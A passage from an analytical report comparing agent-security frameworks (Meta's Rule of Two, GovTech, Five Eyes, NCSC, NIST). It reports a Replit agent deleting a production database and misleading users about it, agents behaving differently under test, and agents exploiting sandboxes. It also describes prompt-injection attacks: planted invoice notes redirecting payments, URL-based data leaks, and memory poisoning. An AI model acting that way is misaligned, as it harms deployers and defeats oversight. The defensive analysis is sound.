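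The test also suggests controls. A deployer can shorten the interval by making access expire, and IMDA recommends authorisations that last only for a set time or session. A deployer can also delay an action's effect, as the bank does when it holds payments. The company can use logs of which files a user opened to work out what it has lost, although logs cannot reverse a disclosure.

In some systems, the deployer can require approval at the point where an agent's actions start to have consequences. Tencent's coding assistant reads files without approval by default, but needs approval to edit files, run commands or make network requests. Reading without approval is reasonable if information can leave only through a step that needs approval.

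### OCBC's narrow tasks and MSD's levels of agency

The Singaporean bank OCBC limits autonomy more tightly than Dayos. Its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, uses agents to prepare memos on where clients' wealth came from. The agents extract figures from documents such as tax submissions and property records, then draft and check the memos. Each agent performs one narrow task and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. People review the results at critical points, and the agents have no authority to accept a client or approve credit.

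This design is low-risk on reversibility because a reviewer can correct a draft before anyone relies on it. But the agents read some of a client's most sensitive documents, and narrow tasks do not make a leak any less serious. The clients also supply the documents, so a dishonest client could hide an instruction in them telling the agent to describe a suspicious payment as salary. The reviewer could catch this if they compare the memo with the original documents.

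The drug maker MSD, which has 75,000 employees, comes closest to using a ladder. It sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as permissions, human oversight and data access. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an AI impact assessment, and those at higher levels go to the company's technology architects, with testing where appropriate. For the highest levels, MSD also requires software that enforces policy while the agent runs. MSD is building this software into the gateway that handles its AI traffic and will not enable the higher levels until it is in place.

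Several variables determine an agent's level, so an agent could reach a high one through wide access, weak oversight or both, as with AWS's scopes. The level may therefore be too coarse for deciding which tools to block. This matters less at MSD, where the level mainly determines who reviews the agent, and the reviewers can look at its actual permissions and data before choosing controls.

As a separate access limit, MSD by default allows an agent built into an outside vendor's software to act only within that vendor's products. The vendor may have tested the agent thoroughly there, but is much less likely to have tested actions that cross into other systems.

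### GovTech's risks, capabilities and controls

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which gives more specific instructions than IMDA's framework. A capability is a kind of action that a system can carry out autonomously, such as running code, making payments or searching the internet. Each capability brings certain risks, and each risk has recommended controls. Other risks come from parts that agents generally share, such as the model and its tools. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* lists 46 risks and 88 controls.

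Khoo and colleagues are sceptical of schemes that add controls when an agent crosses a threshold for a property such as autonomy, because such properties are hard to measure and the thresholds are hard to set. It is usually easier to establish whether an agent can run code.

Autonomy still matters because the definition of one capability depends on it. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* classes an agent that sends emails autonomously as capable of official communication, which Khoo and colleagues define as publishing without human oversight. The email assistant therefore gains this capability when the deployer removes its approval gate. The register's controls for communications include human approval on sensitive matters and predefined templates. The deployer could remove the gate for routine replies but would have to keep it for the messages most likely to cause harm.

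The team then rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and the organisation sets a minimum for both. In one example, a research agent faces 38 possible risks. With minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 risks remain, which require 17 controls. In a second example, a more cautious company sets the minimum likelihood at 3 for a coding agent and keeps 25 risks. The coding agent has more capabilities, but Khoo and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the lower minimum. Two organisations could therefore require different controls for the same agent.

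Separate minimums for impact and likelihood can also remove the wrong risks. The research agent's thresholds would exclude a catastrophic and irreversible loss with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3, but keep a moderate problem with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4. Liu and colleagues' rule would keep the catastrophic risk, because one top rating is enough for the highest tier.

The ratings can also be circular, like the Cloud Security Alliance's risk scores. The research agent's developers rate the likelihood of a compromised model at 1 because they already use models from trusted providers. This puts the risk below the threshold, so the control that requires trusted models no longer applies. Rating each risk as though no controls were in place would avoid this. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

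The framework's most distinctive feature is that it ranks controls instead of agents. GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* defines three tiers:

| Control tier | What the team must do | Examples from the register |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, cardinal | Adopt it as written, with no waiver | Human confirmation before high-impact or irreversible tool actions; versioning or recoverable deletion for stored files; redaction of personal data from outputs |
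| Level 1, standard | Adopt it or adapt it sensibly | Human approval for destructive changes to databases, tables or files; minimum permissions for the task |
| Level 2, best practice | Consider it, especially for high-risk systems | No access to personal or sensitive data unless strictly required |

Ranking the controls lets a team see which ones are negotiable, which a single autonomy level cannot do. But the entries overlap. Permanently deleting a database table counts both as an irreversible tool action, which needs confirmation at Level 0, and as a destructive change, which needs approval at Level 1. A team that wants to adapt the approval step cannot tell whether it is allowed to.

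The ranking also gives preventing data loss priority over preventing exposure. Recoverable deletion is mandatory, while keeping agents away from sensitive data they do not need is only good practice. Ranking by reversibility would put exposure first, because a backup can restore a deleted file but nothing can make a disclosed one secret again. Mandatory redaction of personal data helps, but the filter has to recognise the data every time, whereas an agent that never had access cannot leak it.

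## Meta's Rule of Two and controls based on access

GovTech's framework starts from what an agent can do and uses autonomy mainly to define one capability. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published on 31 October 2025, is simpler and uses three yes-or-no questions instead of levels or scores. The questions cover what an agent can read, reach and change, and the developer's answers determine whether it may work unsupervised.

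### The lethal trifecta

Meta drew on an idea from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker whose text the agent reads can make it find private data and send it out, but removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

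Willison's examples include a connector that links agents to GitHub, a site where developers store code. Through it, an agent could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish what it found as a proposed change to a public project. External communication is easy to overlook. An agent can leak stolen text by putting it in the web address of an image it loads or of a link it shows the user to click.

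Filters that detect malicious text are a weak substitute for removing one of the three properties. Willison says that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study that Willison describes in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

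Meta modeled its rule on one from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes the project's 2019 "Rule Of 2", under which code should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. A browser can hardly avoid untrustworthy web pages, so its developers have to write in a safe language or run the code in a sandbox.

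### Two properties out of three

Meta labels its three properties A, B and C:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these three properties within a session, which lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context window (the text the model is working from). If a task needs all three in one session, the agent must not operate autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the limit to last until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

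Meta works through the combinations with an email agent much like the one that received the request for supplier bank details:

| Properties kept | Change to the email agent | How this blocks the attack | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reads mail only from trusted senders | The stranger's instruction never reaches the model | An attacker takes over a trusted sender's account |
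| A and C | Has no access to private data or sensitive systems | The model may obey the instruction but finds no bank details | The agent can't do most of its job |
| A and B | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a human checks the draft | The agent may find the bank details but can't send them to the attacker | A misleading summary persuades the employee to send them |

The second option makes little sense for a mailbox, but it suits Meta's example of a research assistant that browses the web in a sandbox, without the user's logged-in accounts. A travel assistant needs both web pages and personal details, so Meta restricts C. A human confirms each booking or payment. The agent can open only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has composed itself, which prevents it from sending out stolen data hidden in an address.

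Meta's last example, an internal coding agent, differs most from the autonomy scales. The agent writes and runs code across a company's systems, including some production systems, with as little human intervention as possible. AWS would place it in Scope 3 or higher because it changes stored data without approval. Under the Rule of Two, it can run unsupervised if the developers remove property A by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it.

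### Whether the permitted pairs are safe

Willison liked the rule because its "change state" property also covers sabotage, while the lethal trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected to the label for A and C in Meta's original diagram, which marked every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted content and can change state may do harm without access to private data. An exception for that pair would make the rule less simple.

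Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can write to and communicate with only systems that don't matter to its user's security, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection but makes B much harder to judge. Suppose an agent reads public comments and posts replies from a company's social media account. It has no private data, but an injected instruction could make it post a link to a scam. If the account counts as a sensitive system, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision; otherwise, it may post freely. The developer has to decide how much harm the agent could do through the account, which is the kind of impact judgement that FIPS 199 and Singapore's framework call for.

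### What yes-or-no questions gain

Most of the answers are nevertheless easier to establish than an autonomy level. Two assessors who read the same configuration will usually agree on whether an agent can open web pages or send mail, without running benchmark tasks or choosing a success threshold. The answers also stay the same when the developer installs a better model. ExxonMobil's cap on permission rises with capability, but an agent with no route out of the company can't send data to an attacker, however capable it is.

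Meta suggests that tools could declare which properties they involve, so that a developer would know in advance whether a call will succeed, fail or need approval. For example, a tool that reads incoming mail would declare A and B, and connecting it to a tool that posts to the web would trigger a request for approval.

The rule is less useful for ranking agents that have all three properties. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, observes that agents in companies often combine private data, untrusted content and external communication. The Rule of Two puts all of these agents in the same category, whether they handle lunch orders or payroll.

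### A test on a team of agents

A developer might try to satisfy the rule by dividing the three properties among several agents. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested this with a simulated team of agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. One agent reads supplier email, and four others check invoices, approve payments, make payments and coordinate the work. Each agent satisfies the Rule of Two by itself. For example, the email agent has only property A, and the payment agent has B and C.

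But the agents pass text to one another, so Alhindi extended the rule to the whole team. The method maps every path that text can take between agents, including through shared records. R(U) is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, and R(P) is the set that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if any agent belongs to both sets and can change state or communicate externally. Four of the five agents met this condition. Hidden instructions could reach even the payment agent, through notes the invoice agent wrote in a shared ledger.

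Alhindi then sent the team a genuine invoice with a malicious note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account before approving the invoice. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account 7 times. The attacker received no money because the team had already approved each invoice with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

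For comparison, Alhindi replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 runs, the note reached no agent and no account changed. The results show that checking agents one at a time can miss a working attack, but the rate of 7 in 40 is weak evidence about other systems because it comes from one team, one malicious email and one older model, GPT-4o mini.

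The malicious email came from the supplier's usual address, as if the attacker had taken over the mailbox. Reading only mail from trusted senders, as Meta suggests, would not have kept it out. Extracting fixed fields protected the team because it didn't depend on who had sent the message.

Some tasks require a model to read untrusted text. *L3M* (2026), a paper on a system for running agents, describes a "quarantined reader" for sorting bug reports. A separate agent with no access to files or the network reads the report and answers one question, such as whether it describes a fault in a particular component. Software accepts only one of three fixed words as the answer and passes that word to the main agent. A malicious report can make the reader choose the wrong word but can't pass an instruction to the main agent. Each answer carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits. This protection is lost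 if the main agent also reads the report.

### Properties that change during a session

An agent's properties can change while it works. An email assistant that has read only colleagues' messages has properties B and C, and it gains A when it opens its first message from a stranger. A single assessment before deployment would miss this change unless it covered everything the agent might read.

Meta permits some changes to an agent's properties within a session. An agent might start with A and C, browsing the internet without private data, and then make a one-way switch to internal systems with its external communication turned off. The switch has to be one-way because any malicious text from the first stage is still in the context window, and an agent that regained external communication after reading internal data could follow an attacker's instruction to send that data out. Meta doesn't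 detail how to enforce the switch, but the aim is to stop an attack from getting from A through B to C.

Starting a fresh session doesn't always remove the danger, because many agents save notes for later. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by a leader of agent security work at the nonprofit OWASP, describes an attack that planted text in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini and influenced its behaviour weeks later. An agent with this kind of memory could read a malicious page on Monday and open a private mailbox on Friday, and each session would satisfy the rule. A developer would have to treat the saved notes as untrusted input, just as Alhindi's method treats the shared ledger as a path for untrusted text.

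### Mistakes and degrees of damage

Agents can also do harm without prompt injection. Sotiropoulos describes a Replit coding agent that, with no attacker involved, invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. Meta's internal coding agent can access and change production systems, so it could make the same mistake while satisfying the Rule of Two. Meta acknowledges that the rule is not sufficient protection against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

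Like Huang's grid, the three questions leave out how much an agent can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. The answer to C is yes both for an agent that saves a draft and for one that wires a million dollars. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, adds a rough measure that multiplies scope by severity. A security team would consider, for example, whether a hijacked agent could reach one file or the whole organisation, and whether the result would be an annoyance or a data exposure.

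Narrower access reduces the damage but can't prevent every harmful use of a tool the agent needs. Alhindi measured this on banking and messaging tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. When the agent could call every function, 48% of prompt injection attacks succeeded. When it could call only the functions each task required, 7% succeeded, and the agent completed nearly as many tasks under attack (43% instead of 46%). These results are close to a best case because Alhindi took the list of required functions from the benchmark's solutions.

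Every attack that still succeeded used only functions the task needed. In about half of them, the agent needed the payment function to pay a bill, and the attack used it to pay the attacker instead. A yes-or-no permission to make payments doesn't control who receives them. A deployer would need a further rule about recipients or amounts, or a human to check the payment.

### Least agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) has a principle that applies whether or not an attacker is involved. On 9 December 2025, it published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, a list of the most critical security risks of agents, from hijacked goals to agents that act against their purpose (OWASP, 2025). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, write that OWASP had already warned about "excessive agency" but felt it had to cover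 agent security in more depth.

The new list includes a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines as giving agents the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege limits which tools an agent can use, and least agency also limits when it may use them without checking with a human. Least privilege might allow the email assistant a send tool, since its job includes answering mail, but under least agency the deployer would also have to justify letting it send messages without approval.

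The principle can also mean not using an agent at all. According to the security company ThreatLocker, OWASP uses it to mean avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where agentic behaviour adds no value. If most of the morning's questions are about delivery dates, an ordinary program could look up the date and fill in a template. Because the program wouldn't use a model, there would be none for a hidden instruction to redirect.

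Sotiropoulos gives an example of why permissions alone are not enough. A user asks an agent to "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's input causes the agent to mistake current records for old ones, so it deletes them and emails the summary and the affected data to an outsider. The agent has permission to delete records and send email, and every call complies with policy. If a person had to approve deletions, they could notice that the records were current.

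Least agency is harder to verify than the Rule of Two because "minimum autonomy" depends on what counts as doing the task adequately. A company that wants two hundred replies a day could argue that sending them without approval is the minimum. Organisations also interpret the term differently. Anthropic describes least agency as granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task. This description is almost the same as least privilege and doesn't mention human oversight.

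### Supervision as the remedy

The Rule of Two also depends on autonomy, although none of its three questions mentions it. An agent with all three properties may still run if a human supervises it, and Meta treats human approval of outgoing drafts as a way to remove property C. Removing the email assistant's approval gate therefore gives it property C as well as A and B, although its tools and passwords stay the same. A developer needs to know which actions require approval to answer the question about C.

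With AWS's scopes or the Cloud Security Alliance's levels, a deployer first establishes how autonomous an agent is and then looks up its controls. Meta's Rule of Two instead starts with what the agent can access and limits its autonomy accordingly. Under the rule, an assistant that reads strangers' mail, searches a private mailbox and writes to anyone must have supervision. This requirement is more definite than what most autonomy scales provide, at least for prompt injection attacks.

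Meta doesn't specify how often the supervisor must intervene. As with the Cloud Security Alliance's Level 2, approving a plan in advance may not be enough, because the check has to come after the agent reads the untrusted content and before the harmful action takes effect. Meta concedes that some background processes will be hard to fit into the rule because human approval would disrupt them or wouldn't work. It is researching oversight agents that could take over some of the checks, but for now it prefers human approval and traditional software limits.

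Access limits can in turn restrict what a supervisor can approve. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a system in which the account owner sets a policy that neither the agent nor the approver can override. A second policy for each agent can narrow the owner's limits but not widen them, and an approval releases only the request that the human saw. If the owner forbids mail to unknown addresses, the email with the supplier's bank details stays blocked even if the employee clicks "approve".

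## What the Five Eyes agencies and NIST recommend for autonomous agents

Six government cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) also put access first. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and its five partners issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May 2026. The United States contributed two agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA).

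The agencies advise developers to evaluate agents "across different levels of autonomy" and operators to use "graduated autonomy", but they do not define the levels. They accept the idea behind the scales, and write that greater autonomy amplifies the impact of design flaws, misconfigurations and incomplete oversight. However, their controls mostly depend on what an agent can access or how much harm a particular action could do.

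### Privileges

According to ASD's ACSC and its partners, an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. Their examples of excessive privileges include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

In a longer scenario, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company checks these permissions only when it first deploys the agent, and other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent.

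The agencies blame excessive privileges, unexamined trust and weak identity controls. Human approval of each payment might also have stopped the theft, but narrower access would have protected the company even if the approver had been careless.

Still, risk doesn't depend only on privileges. Removing the approval gate from the email assistant left its privileges unchanged but made a theft much more likely to succeed. CISA (2026) blurred the distinction between privileges and autonomy when it announced the guidance. It described one recommendation as limiting an agent's autonomy by not giving it broad or unrestricted access. A deployer could follow that recommendation by restricting the email assistant to one mailbox and still let it answer strangers without supervision.

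### Low-risk tasks first

The agencies write that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including dropping a low-value process. OWASP's principle of least agency can similarly mean using no agent at all.

The guidance doesn't define "low-risk" or give a test for it. A strict reader would rule out the email assistant because its mailbox contains supplier bank details, even though answering questions about delivery dates sounds low-risk. That reader would also reject Bank of Singapore's memo-writing agents because they read clients' tax documents.

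The agencies also don't make clear whether the restriction is permanent. In their introduction, they limit agents to low-risk tasks, but in their conclusion they tell organisations to begin with such tasks and deploy agents incrementally. They also recommend controls for "high-risk agents" and high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody went beyond low-risk work. They most plausibly mean that organisations should start with low-risk tasks and need good evidence before going further.

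### Expanding access and autonomy

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a phased deployment in which agents' access and autonomy increase progressively. Operators should use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them and when to reduce them after failures. Australia's ASD later gave similar advice about agents for cyber defence. It wants autonomy to increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

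The agencies do not specify how long a phase should last or what result would justify moving to the next. The Agentic Trust Framework's minimum periods and accuracy thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but an auditor can check them.

The agencies also point out that agents based on language models may behave differently when tested, so good results do not guarantee the same behaviour in use. Developers can partly address this by varying test timing and conditions, as the agencies recommend. They can also test each planned expansion before making it. For the email assistant, this would mean sending it hostile messages with the gate removed, in a sandbox where nothing can reach a real recipient.

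Expanding access and autonomy one at a time would also be safer. If a deployer gives the assistant a second mailbox and removes its gate in the same week, a later mistake is harder to trace to either change. Huang's suggested path avoids this by returning an agent to closer supervision when it gains write access.

### Approval and reversibility

Feng and colleagues' Level 4 agents must ask before taking consequential actions, but the paper leaves open who decides which actions need approval. The agencies assign that decision to the system's designers or operators, who must not delegate it to the agent. An injected instruction therefore cannot remove the approval requirement by misleading the model.

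ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend human approval before any high-impact action. Their examples of actions where errors could do serious harm are resetting a system, deleting critical records and network egress (sending data out of the network). Network egress includes data sent inside a web address, which an approval step for outgoing email would not catch. Read literally, the recommendation would also require approval for every web page a research agent opens, so a deployer would have to approve a list of destinations in advance and ask a human only about the rest.

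The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. High-stakes actions also need a human's approval. Multiple agents could catch an isolated mistake, but they offer less protection against prompt injection if they all read the same malicious text. In Alhindi's test on a team of payment agents, a malicious note spread from one agent to another.

The agencies also ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to apply "appropriate safeguards". Singapore's assessment is similar but rates the whole agent rather than each action. For the email assistant, saving a draft would have little impact and be easy to undo, while sending a message to a stranger would be permanent. The agencies do not provide a scale for these ratings or say which safeguards each rating calls for.

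The agencies recommend two kinds of reversal. The first is the ability to reverse a task's effects after it has run. The second is rollback mechanisms that return the agent itself to "known-good agent behaviours". Rolling back an agent does not undo what it has already done. For example, restoring last week's version of the email assistant would not recall messages that the faulty version had sent.

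Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies advise organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

### What applies to every agent

An appendix to the guidance lists security measures an organisation should have in place before introducing any agent. Other recommendations depend on an action's stakes, the sensitivity of the system or experience with the agent.

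| Basis for the recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Every agent | Least privilege; credentials that expire when the job ends; sandboxed infrastructure; threat modelling; tested incident response plans |
| Stakes of the action | Approval by several agents or by a human; credentials issued only when a high-impact action needs them |
| Risk or sensitivity of the system | A separate domain for high-risk agents; particular attention to whether an agent can evade security measures |
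| Experience with the agent | More access and autonomy after good evaluations; less after failures |

Only the last row deals directly with autonomy. Under this Five Eyes guidance, the deployer puts controls in place first, then uses the evidence to decide how much autonomy to give the agent. AWS's scopes work in the opposite order, with an agent's autonomy determining its controls.

The first row fixes a weakness in schemes that begin with a light set of controls. Unlike NIST's low baseline, the guidance requires least privilege for every agent, including one that never acts without approval. In one of its scenarios, a company gives an agent that installs software patches broad write access to the files on its computers. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. Without write access to the logs, the agent could not have deleted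 them, regardless of how much supervision it had.

### Britain's interim advice

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, pays more attention to autonomy in its own advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC had already told organisations in May 2026 to "start small" with agents and to apply existing cyber hygiene and governance. Swift, a practitioner, objected in Information Security Buzz that the NCSC had listed "legacy security best practices" instead of ones specific to agents.

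The NCSC published more detailed advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things that nobody had sanctioned or intended. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

Before choosing controls, an organisation should decide how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk to accept. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person approves actions before they happen. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the agent's work.

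These categories are easy to understand, but they don't come with separate lists of controls. The organisation works out which controls it needs by modelling the threats to its own agent, including the agent's prompts, tools and networks.

The NCSC reasons that the potential impact of a failure grows with an agent's autonomy, while Singapore's IMDA treats autonomy as a factor in how likely a failure is. Both can be right, because people are less likely to catch an unsupervised agent's mistakes, and the agent can repeat them many times before anyone steps in.

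Some of the NCSC's recommendations, like some in the Five Eyes guidance, apply to every agent. According to Turner, each agent should run in a sandbox and have its own identity, with only the permissions its task requires. The organisation should log what the agent does and be able to halt it immediately. To halt an agent, the NCSC also recommends controls that cut off network access and the connection to the model. Without the model, the agent cannot produce another step, even if some of its software is still running.

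Other recommendations depend on the level of risk. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, named people responsible for the agent and real-time monitoring. If a failure would be worse than the organisation can tolerate, the organisation may also need safeguards such as classifiers, which flag suspicious content, or deterministic provers, which use formal logic to check that set rules hold. For particularly high-risk work, the strongest option is a disconnected environment with the necessary tools and information downloaded in advance.

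The NCSC also suggests that organisations expand autonomy in stages, starting with experiments during office hours, when people are available to supervise. A human on the loop provides no protection if nobody is watching, so it suggests allowing night and weekend work only once the controls have proved effective.

### Levels of network isolation

The NCSC does use numbered levels, but for the sandbox rather than the agent. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes four levels of network restriction. The last column of the table applies them to the email assistant.

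| Level | What the agent can reach | Effect on the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | Stolen details can leave by email or in a web address |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | It can't open the attacker's web page, but can still send mail through the mail server |
| 3 | Only the AI model's service | It can draft replies to messages copied into the sandbox, but can't send them |
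| 4 | Nothing outside; the model runs in the sandbox | As at Level 3, and the text never goes to an outside model provider |

A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other workloads and isn't isolated from them to an agent on dedicated hardware. The NCSC warns that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in a sandbox, so it recommends using several layers of isolation and checking the configuration regularly.

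These levels are more precise than most autonomy levels. An engineer can determine the network level by trying to connect to a site that is not on the approved list, without judging how independent the agent is. The level also stays the same when someone installs a better model, unless that model finds a way around the network restrictions.

However, isolation does not always stop an agent from leaking data. Heaton argues that an approved list of destinations closes the route through which an agent with read-only access can leak data, but this is true only if none of those destinations will pass the data on to an attacker. The email assistant's list has to include the mail server, which will deliver a message to anyone. The deployer therefore also has to restrict who can receive messages, or else withhold the send tool.

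The levels also do not determine how isolated an agent should be. The NCSC recommends denying network access by default and allowing only the connections a task requires. Two companies with the same unsupervised agent could both follow that advice and still choose different levels, because one is willing to copy data into the sandbox by hand and the other considers this too slow.

### NIST's overlays for single and multiple agents

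NIST is working on control overlays, a more prescriptive approach. Agencies currently have to tailor NIST's SP 800-53 baselines to agents themselves, and an overlay does much of that tailoring in advance. NIST's notice *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance that results from tailoring a baseline. An overlay for agents could add least privilege to the low baseline.

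NIST originally called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 it announced a new name, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). The change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which requires US executive departments and agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". NIST did not change documents it had already issued.

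An "SI agent" in a US government document is what other publications call an AI agent. The new term does not imply that a system exceeds human abilities, and NIST's project on "super intelligence" also covers ordinary predictive models.

NIST plans overlays for five uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single-agent systems, multi-agent systems and the work of AI developers. It therefore divides agents by whether they work alone or together, not by how autonomous they are.

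This division reflects a difference in risk, because a team of agents has communication channels that a single agent lacks, and one compromised agent can mislead others that trust it. An overlay for multi-agent systems could require authentication between agents and checks on the text they exchange, which would be pointless for an agent that works alone.

But the number of agents is a poor guide to how much harm they can do. The Replit coding agent deleted a production database without help from a second agent. ExxonMobil's data-repair system has several agents, but a human approves its consequential actions. The email assistant would remain a single-agent system after its deployer removed the approval gate, so the same overlay would apply.

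The boundary between single-agent and multi-agent systems may also be hard to draw. The Five Eyes agencies note that some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task. An agent that usually works alone could therefore become a multi-agent system halfway through a difficult request. A deployer would need to either apply the multi-agent overlay from the start or prevent the agent from creating sub-agents.

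NIST could still take autonomy into account within each overlay, for instance by requiring more monitoring where no human approves actions. It has not yet shown whether it will. As of 20 October 2026, it had released a concept paper (August 2025) and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI (January 2026), but no draft of either overlay for agents.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses autonomy as a criterion. The US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published its ten voluntary practices in October, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks "with limited human supervision". The phrase does not set a threshold for how limited the supervision must be.

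### The Center for Internet Security's guide

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit whose security controls many organisations use, wrote its AI Agent Companion Guide with the companies Astrix Security and Cequence Security. CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* summarises the guide's requirements, which include strict lists of permitted tools, limits on privileges, identity and access controls for every tool call, and records of every action. The guide also requires human involvement in high-impact actions, and none of these requirements depends on an autonomy grade.

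CIS instead distinguishes agents by who manages the runtime, the software environment the agent operates in. The manager may be the provider, the company that uses the agent, or a local device or application the agent is embedded in. CIS considers this important because whoever manages the runtime controls the agent's memory, logs and tools.

The controls a deployer can apply depend partly on who manages the agent's runtime. A company that runs its own email assistant can place a gate in front of the send tool. If the provider runs it, the company may depend on a setting that the provider offers, and may not be able to inspect the full logs. The agent could be equally autonomous in both cases, so the deployer still has to work out which controls it needs.

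### Deciding how much is enough

There are good reasons to write guidance without autonomy levels. A single level can cover agents with very different permissions, as AWS's Scope 3 does. If requirements apply to all agents, a deployer can't avoid least privilege or logging by claiming a low level. Rating individual actions lets a company automate harmless drafts while still requiring a check before messages go to strangers.

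The technology is also changing quickly. An organisation can fit general recommendations into its existing security programme, as ASD's ACSC and its partners strongly advise, and it doesn't have to reclassify every agent whenever someone revises a scale.

The agencies recommend more than a hundred practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. These range from basic measures, such as limiting privileges, to demanding ones, such as requiring agents to prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. Apart from the prerequisites in the appendix, the agencies do not indicate which practices a small company should adopt first, or which it can skip for an agent that only sorts a shared inbox, so the deployer has to work this out.

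Two careful companies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same email assistant. One might let it reply to known customers automatically because it considers those replies low-impact, while the other might consider any outgoing message high-impact because nobody can recall it. Both could cite the Five Eyes guidance, and an auditor would have no common standard for choosing between them. A company could also describe an agent as low-risk just to avoid delays.

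A written justification makes such decisions easier to challenge. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises organisations to build defensible records of how they reduce risk. It expects compliance demands to increase, partly because of NIST's work on standards for agents. For the email assistant, a useful record would list each kind of action, its worst plausible result, how quickly someone would notice a mistake, and why the chosen safeguard is sufficient.

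Government agencies could take over part of this work without creating a scale of autonomy. They could rank their recommended controls, as Singapore's GovTech does, so that deployers know which ones are mandatory. They could also publish ratings for common actions, such as emailing an unfamiliar address, changing a user's permissions or deleting a backup. Deployers would still have to adjust these ratings to their own systems, but they would all start from the same examples, and an auditor could ask them to explain any changes.

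## Agents whose autonomy the user sets

Two developers at the same company can run the same coding agent, and one may approve every command while the other is never asked to approve one. A single autonomy level for the product would be wrong for at least one of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) therefore treats autonomy as a property of each deployment, which depends on the model's behavior, the user's supervision and the product's design.

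### Permission settings in Claude Code and Codex

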